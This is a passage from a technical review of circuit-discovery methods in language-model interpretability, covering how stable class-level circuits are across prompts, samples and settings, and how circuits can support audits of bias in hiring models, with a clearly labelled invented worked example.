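The experiment found that the extra edges had an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own condition, which was statistically significant in all five models. The researchers attribute this advantage to the ablation method, because it shrank to at most 1.2 points when they replaced activations with zero. This is weak evidence, since zero ablation left the three largest models near chance, where there was little accuracy left to differ. When they used averages instead of zeros, the advantage in those three models was 5 to 7 points, though not statistically significant. A small amount of real specialisation is still possible.

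Another experiment shows little about how the models find the answer. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, almost as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But these results are for the layer where the replacement worked best, which was layer 11 of 12 in Pythia 160M. By then the residual stream may already contain the answer.

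Whole circuits also transferred unevenly. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits for the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the rarer bands' circuits being larger and including most of what the others need. A second experiment, which extracted another 75 circuits for subject-verb agreement, supports this explanation. In that experiment, rarer nouns did not consistently give larger circuits, and the imbalance reversed in four of the five models. Transfer efficiency for subject-verb agreement was 94% to 99%.

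These results cover only word frequency in one family of models. ACDC also ignores token positions, so a circuit may transfer partly because it includes edges at positions where they aren't needed.

### Testing each circuit on the other's inputs

Two groups of prompts can give different circuits because the model uses different mechanisms for them, or because the search picked different edges from a set of interchangeable ones. We would expect low overlap in both cases, so researchers should test each circuit on the other group's prompts before concluding that the mechanisms differ. The circuits should work on those prompts if the edges are interchangeable and fail if the mechanisms are different.

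*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes a simple example. The researchers removed the ten unrelated words from the copying prompts and found new circuits in Pythia 160M. These had a Jaccard index of only 0.54 with the standard circuits. The accuracies were:

| | Short prompts | Standard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit from short prompts | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Circuit from standard prompts | 88.9% | 92.4% |
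| Full model | 88.4% | 98.7% |

On standard prompts, the circuit from short prompts scores 12 points less than the circuit found there. That could look like specialisation, but it also scores 6 points less on short prompts, so it is mostly just a weaker circuit. To separate the two, let a(X, Y) be the accuracy on prompts of type Y of the circuit found on type X. The average advantage of a circuit on its own type is

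[a(X, X) + a(Y, Y) − a(X, Y) − a(Y, X)] / 2

which cancels any overall difference in the quality of the circuits or the difficulty of the prompts. Here it is (82.7 + 92.4 − 80.4 − 88.9) / 2, or 2.9 points. For the models with two rules, it is about 42 points.

Neither the ACC++ study nor Wu and colleagues' main experiment includes a systematic test of this kind, so we don't yet know whether their clusters correspond to different mechanisms. According to the ACC++ descriptions, the circuit for the opposite name order picks out the second item in a pair. If that is right, running this circuit alone on "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" should favour "Daniel", even though the correct answer is "Justin". Accuracy well below 50% over many such prompts would be strong evidence for two mechanisms.

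The test has to work at the level of detail where the circuits differ. Both name orders use the same copying head, so a test that keeps or ablates whole heads would let either signal through, and the circuits might well pass the test. The researcher would have to ablate individual signals instead.

A successful transfer shows that a circuit is sufficient for the other group's prompts, but the intact model may normally use a different route for them. To find out, the researcher can ablate the edges that only one circuit has and measure the damage on both groups. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports results that are consistent with several independent routes but don't demonstrate them. "One mechanism" is therefore a stronger claim than the evidence supports, although finding different circuits clearly doesn't prove that there are several mechanisms.

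If a circuit found on one input fails on another, the model may still be using the same mechanism for both. For example, a feature circuit for a question about Texas would probably fail on one about California because it lacks the California features. Before concluding that the two questions use different mechanisms, a researcher should replace the Texas features with the matching California features and test again.

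### A shared core across 100 prompts

Shared nodes can also mislead, because prompts that share them may still use different circuits. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) study linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept in a model's activations. They built attribution graphs that explain a probe's score instead of the next token, using probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. For each concept, they took the features that best predicted the score in Gemma 2 2B and counted how often these appeared in the graphs for 100 prompts. These features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, while the rest of the graph varied more. They conclude that many different circuits converge on a shared core.

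The count only shows how many prompts a feature appears on, though. Palit and colleagues did not test whether one prompt's circuit works on another. A random feature is also an easy baseline to beat, because most features appear on very few prompts. The most informative sentiment feature appeared on 87 of 100 prompts, but it was almost equally active on positive and negative ones. Palit and colleagues suggest that it detects the kind of text. If so, it is in the core because the prompts are similar, and it can't explain how the model distinguishes praise from criticism.

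For toxicity, two features accounted for most of the signal. One responds to insults about people's intelligence or rationality and appeared on roughly half of the prompts. The other responds to strong expletives and slurs. These could be two parts of one core or mark two sub-classes of toxic text, and clustering the 100 graphs would be an easy way to find out.

Palit and colleagues did run a different kind of cross-test, comparing two graphs for the same prompt, one explaining the toxicity probe's score and the other explaining the next token. Ablating the features found only in the probe's graph cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Ablating those found only in the token's graph changed the token every time and left the score at 101.8. An auditor who traced only the next token would have missed most of what made the toxicity detectable. The separation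 was less clean for truthfulness, where ablating the features found only in the probe's graph changed the next token on 25% of prompts in Gemma 2 2B and had almost no effect on the probe's score in Llama 3.2 1B.

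## How much the result varies with prompts, samples and settings

A class-level circuit depends on which prompts the researchers happened to draw and on their choice of scoring method, ablation and cutoff, but researchers have usually published circuits without a margin of error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the circuit as an estimate and measure how much it changes with the prompts and methods used.

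### Edge effects on different prompts

In this framework, researchers use a sample of clean and corrupted prompt pairs to estimate each edge's average effect over all such pairs in the input class.

Méloux and colleagues measured how much each edge's effect varies between prompts by patching every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, on individual prompts from IOI and the year task ("The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17"). The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of an edge's effect divided by the size of its mean, was often close to 0.5. At that value, an edge with a mean effect of 1 would typically have effects from about 0.5 to 1.5. The coefficient often exceeded 1 when they used EAP's estimates instead of exact effects.

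Méloux and colleagues conclude that stable circuits are hard to find from a finite sample. But the average over many prompts can be precise even when results vary widely between prompts. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by √n, so with 1,000 independent prompts, a coefficient of variation of 0.5 gives a standard error of 1.6% of the mean, and a coefficient of 1 gives 3.2%. The error is larger if the prompts come from a few templates, because they aren't independent. The 3,000 prompts in the earlier example gave about as much precision as 144 independent ones, so a coefficient of 1 would give an error of 8.3%.

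Small errors like these can change which edges make the cutoff. Suppose a researcher keeps 20 edges, and the edges that truly rank 20th and 21st have mean effects of 1.00 and 0.98. With 1,000 independent prompts, the weaker edge would rank above the stronger one in about 18% of samples if the coefficient of variation is 0.5, and in about 33% if it is 1. An edge with a mean effect of 2 would practically never drop out. We should therefore expect edges well above the cutoff to appear in the circuit consistently and edges near it to vary between samples, so a circuit will vary more when many edges lie close to the cutoff.

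### Bootstrapping a circuit

The bootstrap is a standard way to estimate sampling error without collecting new data. For a circuit, the procedure is:

1. From a dataset of N prompt pairs, draw N pairs at random with replacement. Some pairs will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
2. Run the whole discovery method on this resample, including the selection and pruning steps.
3. Repeat until there are at least 100 circuits.
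4. Compute the Jaccard index for every two circuits (4,950 comparisons for 100 circuits), and report the mean and the spread.
5. Measure the faithfulness of each circuit, and report the mean and the spread.

Some methods, such as EAP and EAP-IG, average the scores of individual prompts. A researcher who has stored those scores can average them again instead of repeating the model runs in step 2. ACDC and Edge Pruning would need a full new search for each resample. If the prompts come from templates, resampling whole templates is safer because near-duplicate prompts aren't independent.

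Méloux and colleagues ran 100 resamples with EAP-IG. They also found circuits on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The first three columns of figures give the mean Jaccard index, and the last gives the circuit error, which is the share of prompts where the circuit's answer differs from the full model's:

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases | Circuit error, bootstrap |
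|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year task, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 21% |
| Year task, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 21% |
| IOI, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 66% |
| IOI, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 69% |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 11% |
| Agreement, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run | 80% |
| Agreement, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run | 75% |
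| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run | 8% |
| Reported average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 | 44% |

A Jaccard index of 0.561 means that two 20-edge circuits share about 14 edges. This average includes a perfect score for agreement in GPT-2 small, which is weak evidence of consistency because that circuit has only one edge. The other seven bootstrap figures average 0.50.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Only the one-edge circuit passes. The guideline also needs to account for circuit size. The threshold is strict for two circuits of 20 edges, where a difference of two edges each gives an index of 0.82 and a difference of three gives 0.74. But two random circuits that each contained 90% of a model's edges would also have an index of about 0.82, so circuits that large could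 pass by chance.

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than generating new ones did. This is odd because, in theory, the averages from two bootstrap resamples should differ about as much as those from two fresh samples of the same size. The new datasets were therefore probably larger or easier in some way. For IOI in Llama 3.2 1B, the circuit error was 66% with the bootstrap and 15% with new datasets, which also suggests that the two sets of prompts weren't alike. The comparison is too uneven to show that the general mechanism is fairly robust to shifts in the prompts, which is how Méloux and colleagues interpret the pattern.

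### What paraphrasing did to the circuits

In the published version of this research, paraphrasing gave the highest average overlap of the three tests, and the lowest figure for any model and task was 0.64. Wu and colleagues, whose work on templates the previous section described, cite the research as showing that paraphrased prompts can yield "dramatically different circuits", which doesn't fit these figures. The mismatch may be partly because they cite a 2025 preprint, whose results could differ from those published in 2026.

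Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts from different templates, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. If every paraphrased dataset contains a similar mix of wordings, the average can stay much the same even if the model handles each wording differently. Méloux and colleagues also didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts, for which Wu and colleagues found template groups with almost no edges in common. So the 0.799 neither refutes nor supports the claim that circuits depend on the template.

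The averages in the two columns also cover different tasks. On the five model-task pairs that have both figures, the bootstrap average is 0.43 and the paraphrase average is 0.80, a wider gap than the one between the column averages.

### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues next kept the data fixed and varied the method. For the year task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, they tried seven combinations of settings and compared each circuit with the group's median circuit. The median circuit was identical to the 28-edge circuit that EAP-IG found when they summed scores over prompts and ablated with averages. When they instead took the median score and ablated with values from corrupted prompts, the overlap with the median circuit fell to 0.086.

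That figure reflects two changes, whose separate effects can be worked out from the circuit sizes. Changing only the ablation gave a circuit of 16 edges, all among the original 28, for an overlap of 16/28, or 0.571. Changing the aggregation as well gave ten edges, only three of which were in the original. Some of this drop is due to the circuit's smaller size, because the overlap would have been only 0.357 even if all ten edges had been in the original.

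Changing a single setting can alter the circuit just as much. For IOI in GPT-2 small, standard EAP-IG found 20 edges, while a version that blends activations inside the model instead of the input embeddings found five. Only one of the 24 distinct edges appeared in both circuits, an overlap of 0.042. But replacing the sum with the median gave exactly the same 20 edges as the standard method, and so did replacing corrupted-prompt values with averages. Researchers could not have predicted from general principles which of these choices would matter, so they have to test them.

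Both of those IOI circuits have an error of about 10%, perhaps because they are too small to affect the score much, rather than because GPT-2 small has two nearly separate circuits that work equally well. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, five different IOI circuits with three to 12 edges all had an error of 69% and the same KL divergence from the full model. Such different circuits probably get identical scores because the scores depend mostly on what the ablated remainder of the model does. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges, or about 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small. These results are good evidence that very small circuits are unstable, but larger circuits that do the task well may behave differently.

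Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once on the year task in GPT-2 small and produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Half of those appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30%. In their list of the most frequent edges, four appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, and the most frequent was the edge from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output. Almost all of the model's edges are therefore reliably outside the circuit, a handful are reliably inside, and a few hundred are uncertain.

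The circuit also depends on how the prompts are corrupted. Méloux and colleagues corrupted some by adding random noise to the token embeddings, with strengths from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2. Different amounts of noise show which edges respond to small or large disturbances, so there may be no single right answer, and this variation isn't quite the same as error. A researcher who uses noise should report circuits for several strengths.

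### Conductance, a more stable way to score edges

Some of the variation comes from poor estimates, which better scoring can reduce. EAP-IG's average gradient gives every step between the corrupted and clean prompts the same weight, even though an activation may hardly move in some steps and jump in others. Wu and colleagues use conductance instead, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in that step:

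conductance(a) = Σₖ (gradient at step k) × (a(k+1) − a(k))

They call the resulting method CEAP, for conductance-based EAP. Their proof that it ranks edges better than EAP-IG uses an example like this one. Over three steps, an activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, while the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. The output changes by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 0.67, which is the conductance. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 1.11. A second activation rises by 1 in every step with a constant gradient of 1/3, so both methods give it the correct score of 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first activation higher, although the second has the larger effect.

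Conductance is guaranteed to get this order right when the output is a sum of separate branches, each depending on one edge. Real transformers only approximate this, because later layers combine the branches nonlinearly.

To test stability, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of roughly 10,000 and compared the four resulting circuits at many sizes. They ran a separate test for each template of the agreement, IOI and year tasks in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia 160M and Pythia 2.8B. CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more. They plot the gains as curves and don't give a single summary number.

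CEAP was not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG, so its main advantage is that different samples give more similar circuits. Wu and colleagues checked that these circuits were still faithful to the model, which matters because a method could be perfectly stable by returning the same circuit for every task. CEAP takes as much compute as EAP-IG for a given number of steps, but they used 200 steps for both methods in these models, compared with the five that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov found sufficient for EAP-IG. Four samples are also few for estimating variability, and Méloux and colleagues recommend 100 resamples.

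### When a circuit fails on individual prompts

A circuit can be stable across samples and faithful on average but still do badly on some prompts. In 2024, Miller and colleagues reported that faithfulness varied widely between prompts for circuits that looked good on average. The same year, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the inputs on which published circuits differed most from the full model, and found that the IOI circuit could fail even on ordinary IOI prompts.

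Wu and colleagues argue that extreme scores often come from the metric. They measure unfaithfulness as

U = |1 − Q(circuit) / Q(model)|

where Q is how much the chosen output changes between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. If the full model's output barely changes, the denominator is close to zero and U can be enormous. Suppose the model's output changes by 0.01 on one prompt and the circuit's by 0.21. U is then 20, although the gap is only 0.20. On another prompt, the model's output changes by 0.50 and the circuit's by 0.20. The gap is larger, at 0.30, but U is only 0.6.

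One of the agreement templates in GPT-2 small shows this pattern. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, aiming for 826 edges, so averaging over prompts could not have caused the failures. Most of the prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20. Prompts with the smallest Q(model) tended to have the worst values of U, while the plain gap between circuit and model tended to grow with Q(model). Similar patterns appeared in most of the other templates, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M.

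The results also vary for a reason inside the model, which Wu and colleagues call selective contribution scaling. When the model responds strongly to a prompt, its most important edges contribute much more than usual, while the minor edges contribute about the same amount. A circuit of fixed size therefore captures a smaller share of the total contribution on prompts where the model responds weakly.

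They consider the variation between prompts "largely benign". This seems right for the ratio, and is a good reason to divide the circuit's average change by the model's average change instead of averaging the ratios. But it is less reassuring for an auditor, because a prompt to which the model responds weakly may be one where it is nearly undecided, and then a small gap can change the answer. The argument also doesn't apply to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's result, because they measured KL divergence, which isn't divided by the model's change. An auditor should report the undivided gap between the circuit and the model for the worst prompts, and how often their answers differ.

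A circuit can also look faithful on a single prompt by luck. For the agreement prompt with the extreme score, unfaithfulness (U) was 0.267 with 31 edges but rose to around 80 in a larger circuit. The smaller circuit presumably matched the model's output on that prompt without computing it in the same way. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest a pessimistic version of U, the highest value at the current circuit size or any larger one, which for this prompt would be around 80 even at 31 edges.

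### CIRCUS and the choice of pruning threshold

The pruning threshold matters for attribution graphs of single prompts too. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, offers a cheap way to see how much. The method traces one graph, prunes it with several combinations of node and edge thresholds, and gives each edge a stability score:

s(e) = pruned graphs that contain edge e / all pruned graphs

Edges that survive every setting form the core. Edges that survive at least half the settings but not all are contingent, and the method treats the rest as noise. The extra pruning reuses the same graph, so it adds only about 5.5% to the running time.

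The choice of settings can make the core meaningless. Suppose the three settings keep 60%, 80% and 90% of the influence that passes through nodes, and 95%, 98% and 99% of the influence that passes through edges. Every edge in the first graph is also in the second, and every edge in the second is also in the third. The edges common to all three are then just the edges of the first and smallest graph, so a researcher could have used that setting alone. To avoid this, Parekh crosses the thresholds, so that one setting keeps few nodes but many edges and another does the opposite. The results show how often the core was identical to the graph from a single setting:

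| Settings | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Three nested | 50 of 50 prompts | 20 of 20 prompts |
| Five crossed | 3 of 50 | 0 of 20 |
| Nine crossed | 8 of 50 | 0 of 20 |

Agreement between the three graphs is uninformative for every prompt when the settings are nested, but when the settings are crossed, the core is nearly always a new set of edges.

Several of the paper's other results seem to come from nested settings. Its main claim, that the core is about 40 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs, matches a run with three nested settings, in which the core had 625 edges and the union had 25,478. In a nested run, this figure is the size of the largest graph divided by the size of the smallest. A separate analysis used all 25 combinations of five node thresholds and five edge thresholds. These include the strictest combination, so the core should again be the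 smallest graph.

In the causal test on 20 prompts, patching in the core's nodes from another prompt shifted the output towards that prompt's answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes matched on influence. This is good evidence that the core's nodes matter, but the test's summary lists three settings, so the test probably used the smallest graph rather than a core from crossed settings.

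The core retained more influence than an equal number of edges drawn at random from the union on only 20 of 50 Gemma prompts with five crossed settings, and on 37 with nine. Contingent edges can also be important. In the run with 625 core edges, about 6,200 contingent edges carried 45% of the influence in the union. The stability scores are useful for recording which edges depend on the threshold, but they don't justify ignoring the edges outside the core.

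CIRCUS varies only how one prompt's graph is pruned, so it can't show how much a class-level circuit would change with different prompts. A researcher could extend its idea of crossing settings to a class of inputs by bootstrapping the prompts under several combinations of settings and counting how often each edge appears across all the runs.

### What Certified Circuits guarantees

The bootstrap estimates how much a circuit usually varies. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) instead offers a worst-case guarantee that covers any set of up to *r* changes to the dataset, each adding, removing or replacing one example.

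Their method works with any circuit-finding algorithm. It makes 1,000 copies of the dataset, deleting each example from each copy with probability *p*, and finds a circuit on every copy. If an edge appears in more than a share τ of the circuits, with allowance for sampling error, the method certifies it as part of the circuit. If the edge is absent from more than that share, the method certifies it as outside. Otherwise the method abstains, and the final circuit omits the edge. The number of changes covered is

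r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

To derive the formula, suppose someone replaces *r* examples. This can change the circuit for a copy only if at least one of the replaced examples survives the random deletion. The deletion removes them all with probability pʳ, so the edge's share can fall by at most 1 − pʳ. An edge that starts above τ stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5.

With the settings that Anani and colleagues use for images, τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, which rounds down to one change. Covering five changes with the same τ would require deleting about 89% of the examples from each copy. They report guarantees for up to 59 changes on larger datasets, which requires deleting about 99%. The guarantee covers every possible change within its limit, including the most damaging ones, but the limit is small compared with ordinary sampling variation. A bootstrap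 resample of 1,000 prompts typically leaves out about 368 of them.

The guarantee may also be slightly weaker than the stated theorem, under which the certified decision itself stays the same. Suppose an algorithm includes an edge unless the data contains one particular prompt, which is missing from the original dataset. The edge appears in all the circuits, so the method certifies it. If someone replaces another prompt with that one, the new prompt survives in 40% of the copies and the edge's share falls to 60%. That is still a majority, as the formula guarantees, but a new run that required 95% would abstain on the edge.

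Anani and colleagues tested the method on three image classifiers (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16) and on one language model, GPT-2 small. For the language model, they used EAP-IG to find circuits for IOI, a harder version of IOI and the year task. On prompts like those used to find the circuits, both the ordinary and the certified circuits reached 100% accuracy, but the certified ones were smaller:

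| Task in GPT-2 small | Edges kept by EAP-IG | Edges kept after certification |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 30% | 12.9% |
| Harder IOI | 20% | 12.5% |
| Year task | 4% | 1% |

This suggests that many of the unstable edges weren't needed for the task. Anani and colleagues chose the values of *p* and τ separately for each language task and report the best, so other tasks may not show equally large reductions. Even the certified IOI circuit has about 4,200 edges, far too many to read one by one.

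The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret. On shifted prompts for the harder IOI task, the certified circuit scored 91%, the ordinary circuit 85% and the full model 79%. On ImageNet-A, photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the certified circuits of ResNet-101 scored 94% and the full model 7%. A circuit that corrects the model's errors isn't a faithful account of the model. The image test is also easy to pass because it runs each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%.

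Certification also can't detect a problem that affects the whole dataset. If every prompt allows the same shortcut, the circuit for the shortcut will be stable and the method may well certify it. The guarantee applies only to a fixed algorithm and settings, so it doesn't cover the changes of method that altered circuits so much in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

### A stability report

An analyst could publish the following table with any class-level circuit. For some rows, the last column gives Méloux and colleagues' results for IOI in GPT-2 small.

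| Item | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Number of prompts, and number of sentence patterns | |
| Method | Scoring, aggregation, ablation and cutoff | EAP-IG, summed scores, corrupted-prompt values |
| Size | Edges left after pruning | 20 |
| Bootstrap overlap | Unit resampled (prompts or templates), number of resamples, and mean Jaccard index | Prompts, 100 resamples, 0.67 (below the suggested 0.8) |
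| Bootstrap faithfulness | Mean, and coefficient of variation | Circuit error of 11%, coefficient of 0.24 |
| Edge frequencies | Number of edges in at least 95% of resamples, in 50–95%, and in fewer than 50% | |
| New prompts | Mean overlap between circuits found on newly generated datasets | 0.88 |
| New wording | Mean overlap between circuits found on paraphrased datasets, and the overlap between templates | 0.89 for paraphrases |
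| Settings | Lowest and highest overlap with the reported circuit when one setting changes | 0.04 to 1.00, over six changes |
| Worst prompts | Largest plain gap between circuit and model, and share of prompts with different answers | |
| Certificate, if any | Number of changes covered, *p*, τ, and share of edges on which the method abstained | |

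## Questions that regulators and researchers can put to a class-level circuit

A regulator may want to know whether a hiring model's decisions depend on a protected attribute (a characteristic, such as race or sex, that discrimination law covers), or whether a fix will work on applications nobody has tested. A class-level circuit can help with such questions if the auditor decides in advance what would count as an answer. The regulator rarely needs to know which edges the circuit contains.

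| Question | Design | What to report | Strongest defensible conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model use a protected attribute, and how often? | Change only the attribute on a random sample of real cases, then repeat with the circuit neutralised | Share of decisions that change, and the share of those changes that the circuit and random sets account for | The attribute changes about x% of decisions in this class, mostly through these nodes |
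| Is the mechanism the same across groups or languages? | Find a circuit for each group and test it on the others | Average advantage of a circuit on its own group, with a confidence interval | The circuits are interchangeable to within a stated margin |
| Did a fix change the mechanism or only the output? | Run the same prompts and interventions on the model before and after | Effect of the old circuit on the output in both versions | The old route has kept, or lost, its influence on this class |
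| Will removing a part repair the behaviour without other damage? | Ablate it on held-out prompts, and compare with matched random sets and with a change of prompt | Target behaviour, other abilities, other groups, and share of broken outputs | The edit reduces the behaviour by x on this class, at this measured cost |
| Is a mechanism absent? | Search a random sample with a method that has found a known mechanism | Upper bound on frequency, adjusted for the detection rate | The model uses it on at most x% of the class, if it is as easy to detect as the known one |

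### A worked audit of a hiring model

All the numbers in this example are invented. An employer uses a model to decide whether to interview each applicant for a software job, and the model answers "yes" or "no". An auditor defines the input class as the 40,000 applications the employer received last year and draws 1,000 at random. The auditor writes two versions of each sampled application, identical except that one has a woman's first name and pronouns and the other has a man's.

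| Model's decision | Applications |
|---|---|
| Interview in both versions | 310 |
| Reject in both versions | 610 |
| Interview only the woman | 56 |
| Interview only the man | 24 |

The model selects 36.6% of the women and 33.4% of the men for interview, a gap of 3.2 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.9). But gender changes the decision on 80 applications, or 8.0% (6.5% to 9.8%). The auditor should report both figures, because the gap would be zero if the model had favoured women 40 times and men 40 times, even though gender would still have changed 80 decisions.

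Even 8% is too low if "use" means any influence at all. The model might give gender some weight in most applications, but that weight would change the decision only in close cases. Suppose the swap moves the logit difference between "yes" and "no" by more than 0.1 on 410 of the 1,000 applications. The model then uses gender in 8% or 41% of applications, depending on the definition, so the auditor has to choose one before seeing the results.

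Next, the auditor uses another 500 applications to find the circuit, with the opposite version of each one as its corrupted prompt. The circuit has 120 features. The auditor then returns to the first 1,000 applications and sets each of these features to the same value in both versions, halfway between its two normal values. If the features carry the influence of gender, the two versions should now get the same decision.

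Of the 80 differences, 66 disappear (83%, with an interval of 73% to 89%). A hundred random sets of 120 features, matched for layer and for how often they are active, remove between 2 and 11 differences each. The intervention also creates six new differences as a side effect. The 14 differences that remain may come from a second circuit, which the auditor could look for by clustering the per-prompt circuits for those applications.

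The auditor can now write that changing gendered names and pronouns in this employer's applications for software jobs changes the model's decision in about 8% of cases, more often in women's favour, and that these 120 features account for most of the effect. The evidence doesn't show that the features represent only gender, or that the model would treat men and women alike in applications for other jobs.

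It also covers only names and pronouns. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs written for Singapore and found that language skills gave clues to ethnicity, while hobbies and activities gave clues to gender. *PopResume* (2026) points out that inserting an attribute by hand breaks its natural links with the rest of a CV. If women in the class have more career breaks and the model penalises breaks, swapping names will not reveal the resulting disadvantage to women.

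### Comparing groups and languages

The auditor can compare English with French by running the cross-test described earlier and calculating the average advantage of a circuit on its own language. Because a small sample could miss a real advantage, the auditor should choose a margin in advance, such as three percentage points, and check whether the whole confidence interval lies inside it. An interval from −1.5 to 2.5 supports the claim that the circuits are interchangeable to within three points, while an interval from −6 to 7 is too wide to tell. If the circuits fail on each other's prompts, the auditor must still match features by role before concluding that the mechanisms differ.

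### Whether a fix reached the mechanism

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 paired job postings each. The only model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, and the bias reversed in later generations. They consider this consistent with changes in how developers train models after the initial text-prediction stage. Their test shows that the outputs changed, but not whether developers removed the old mechanism or added another that outweighs it.

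A fix may also work only in the settings where people tested it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) instructed models not to discriminate. In a simple hiring test, interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by about 2% or less in four open models. Under the same instructions, adding a company's name, location and culture description raised the gap to as much as 11% in favour of Black applicants. The instructions had changed the output in the simple test without removing whatever produces the gap.

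An auditor can check a fine-tuned model by running the same interventions on the old and new versions. Suppose that activating the old circuit's gender features raises the probability of an interview by 12 percentage points before fine-tuning. If it still raises it by 11 points afterwards, the route from those features to the decision is intact, even if ordinary applications no longer show a gender gap. Fine-tuning has probably stopped the features from becoming active, and an unusual application might activate them again. If the effect falls to one point, the old route has lost most of its influence on this class of inputs.

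Finding a different circuit after fine-tuning is weaker evidence, because two samples of prompts can give different circuits in the same model. An auxiliary network trained on the old model may also describe the new one poorly, so the auditor should compare the network's reconstruction error on both models.

### Removing a part to repair the behaviour

In the SHIFT experiment, Marks and colleagues used a circuit to guide the repair of a classifier. They built the classifier on Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses using short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender, which is mostly what it did.

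The researchers found a circuit of 67 features for the classifier's decisions. They read examples of text that activated each feature and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, such as a feature that promotes female-associated words in biographies of women. They then set those 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on worst group |
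|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50% in the second column. The worst group is the one of the four gender and profession combinations on which the classifier performs worst. Retraining used the original unbalanced data, so the method came close to balanced training without any labels that separated gender from profession.

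That is impressive, but the case was favourable. The model was tiny, there were only two professions, and the researchers had built the gender cue into the data themselves. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people would recognise a cue they didn't expect.

Karvonen and Marks corrected bias in much larger models without tracing a circuit. At each layer, they took the difference between the average activations for two groups, rescaled it, and made it a unit vector u. They then replaced each activation v with

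v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. This gives every applicant the same value in that direction. They did this for race and gender together, in open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters.

The gaps in interview rates fell below 1% in most settings and below 2.5% in all. The edit also worked when the only hint of race was a college affiliation, such as Howard or Georgetown, although the directions came from a separate synthetic dataset. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The gaps are net differences, so a small gap doesn't rule out opposite changes in individual decisions that cancel out.

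Ablating attention heads has given more mixed results. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes earlier research in which masking a few biased heads reduced measured bias with little loss of performance. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, tested a newer method on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The method prompts a model to say which of two social groups is, for example, more trustworthy, and counts the answer as unfair if it picks either group. It then ablates heads that score highly on unfair answers but not on fair ones.

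Ablating the sets of heads that Alam tested did not make the models fairer. Ablating one set appeared to lower Llama's rate of unfair answers from 0.708 to 0.582, but 31% of the outputs could then not be classified. In Qwen, ablating random sets of heads from the same layers gave rates from 0.641 to 1.000, which is another reason not to rely on a single random control. In another test, removing a role-play instruction from the prompt cut Qwen's rate from 0.967 to 0.180, a far larger effect than ablation had.

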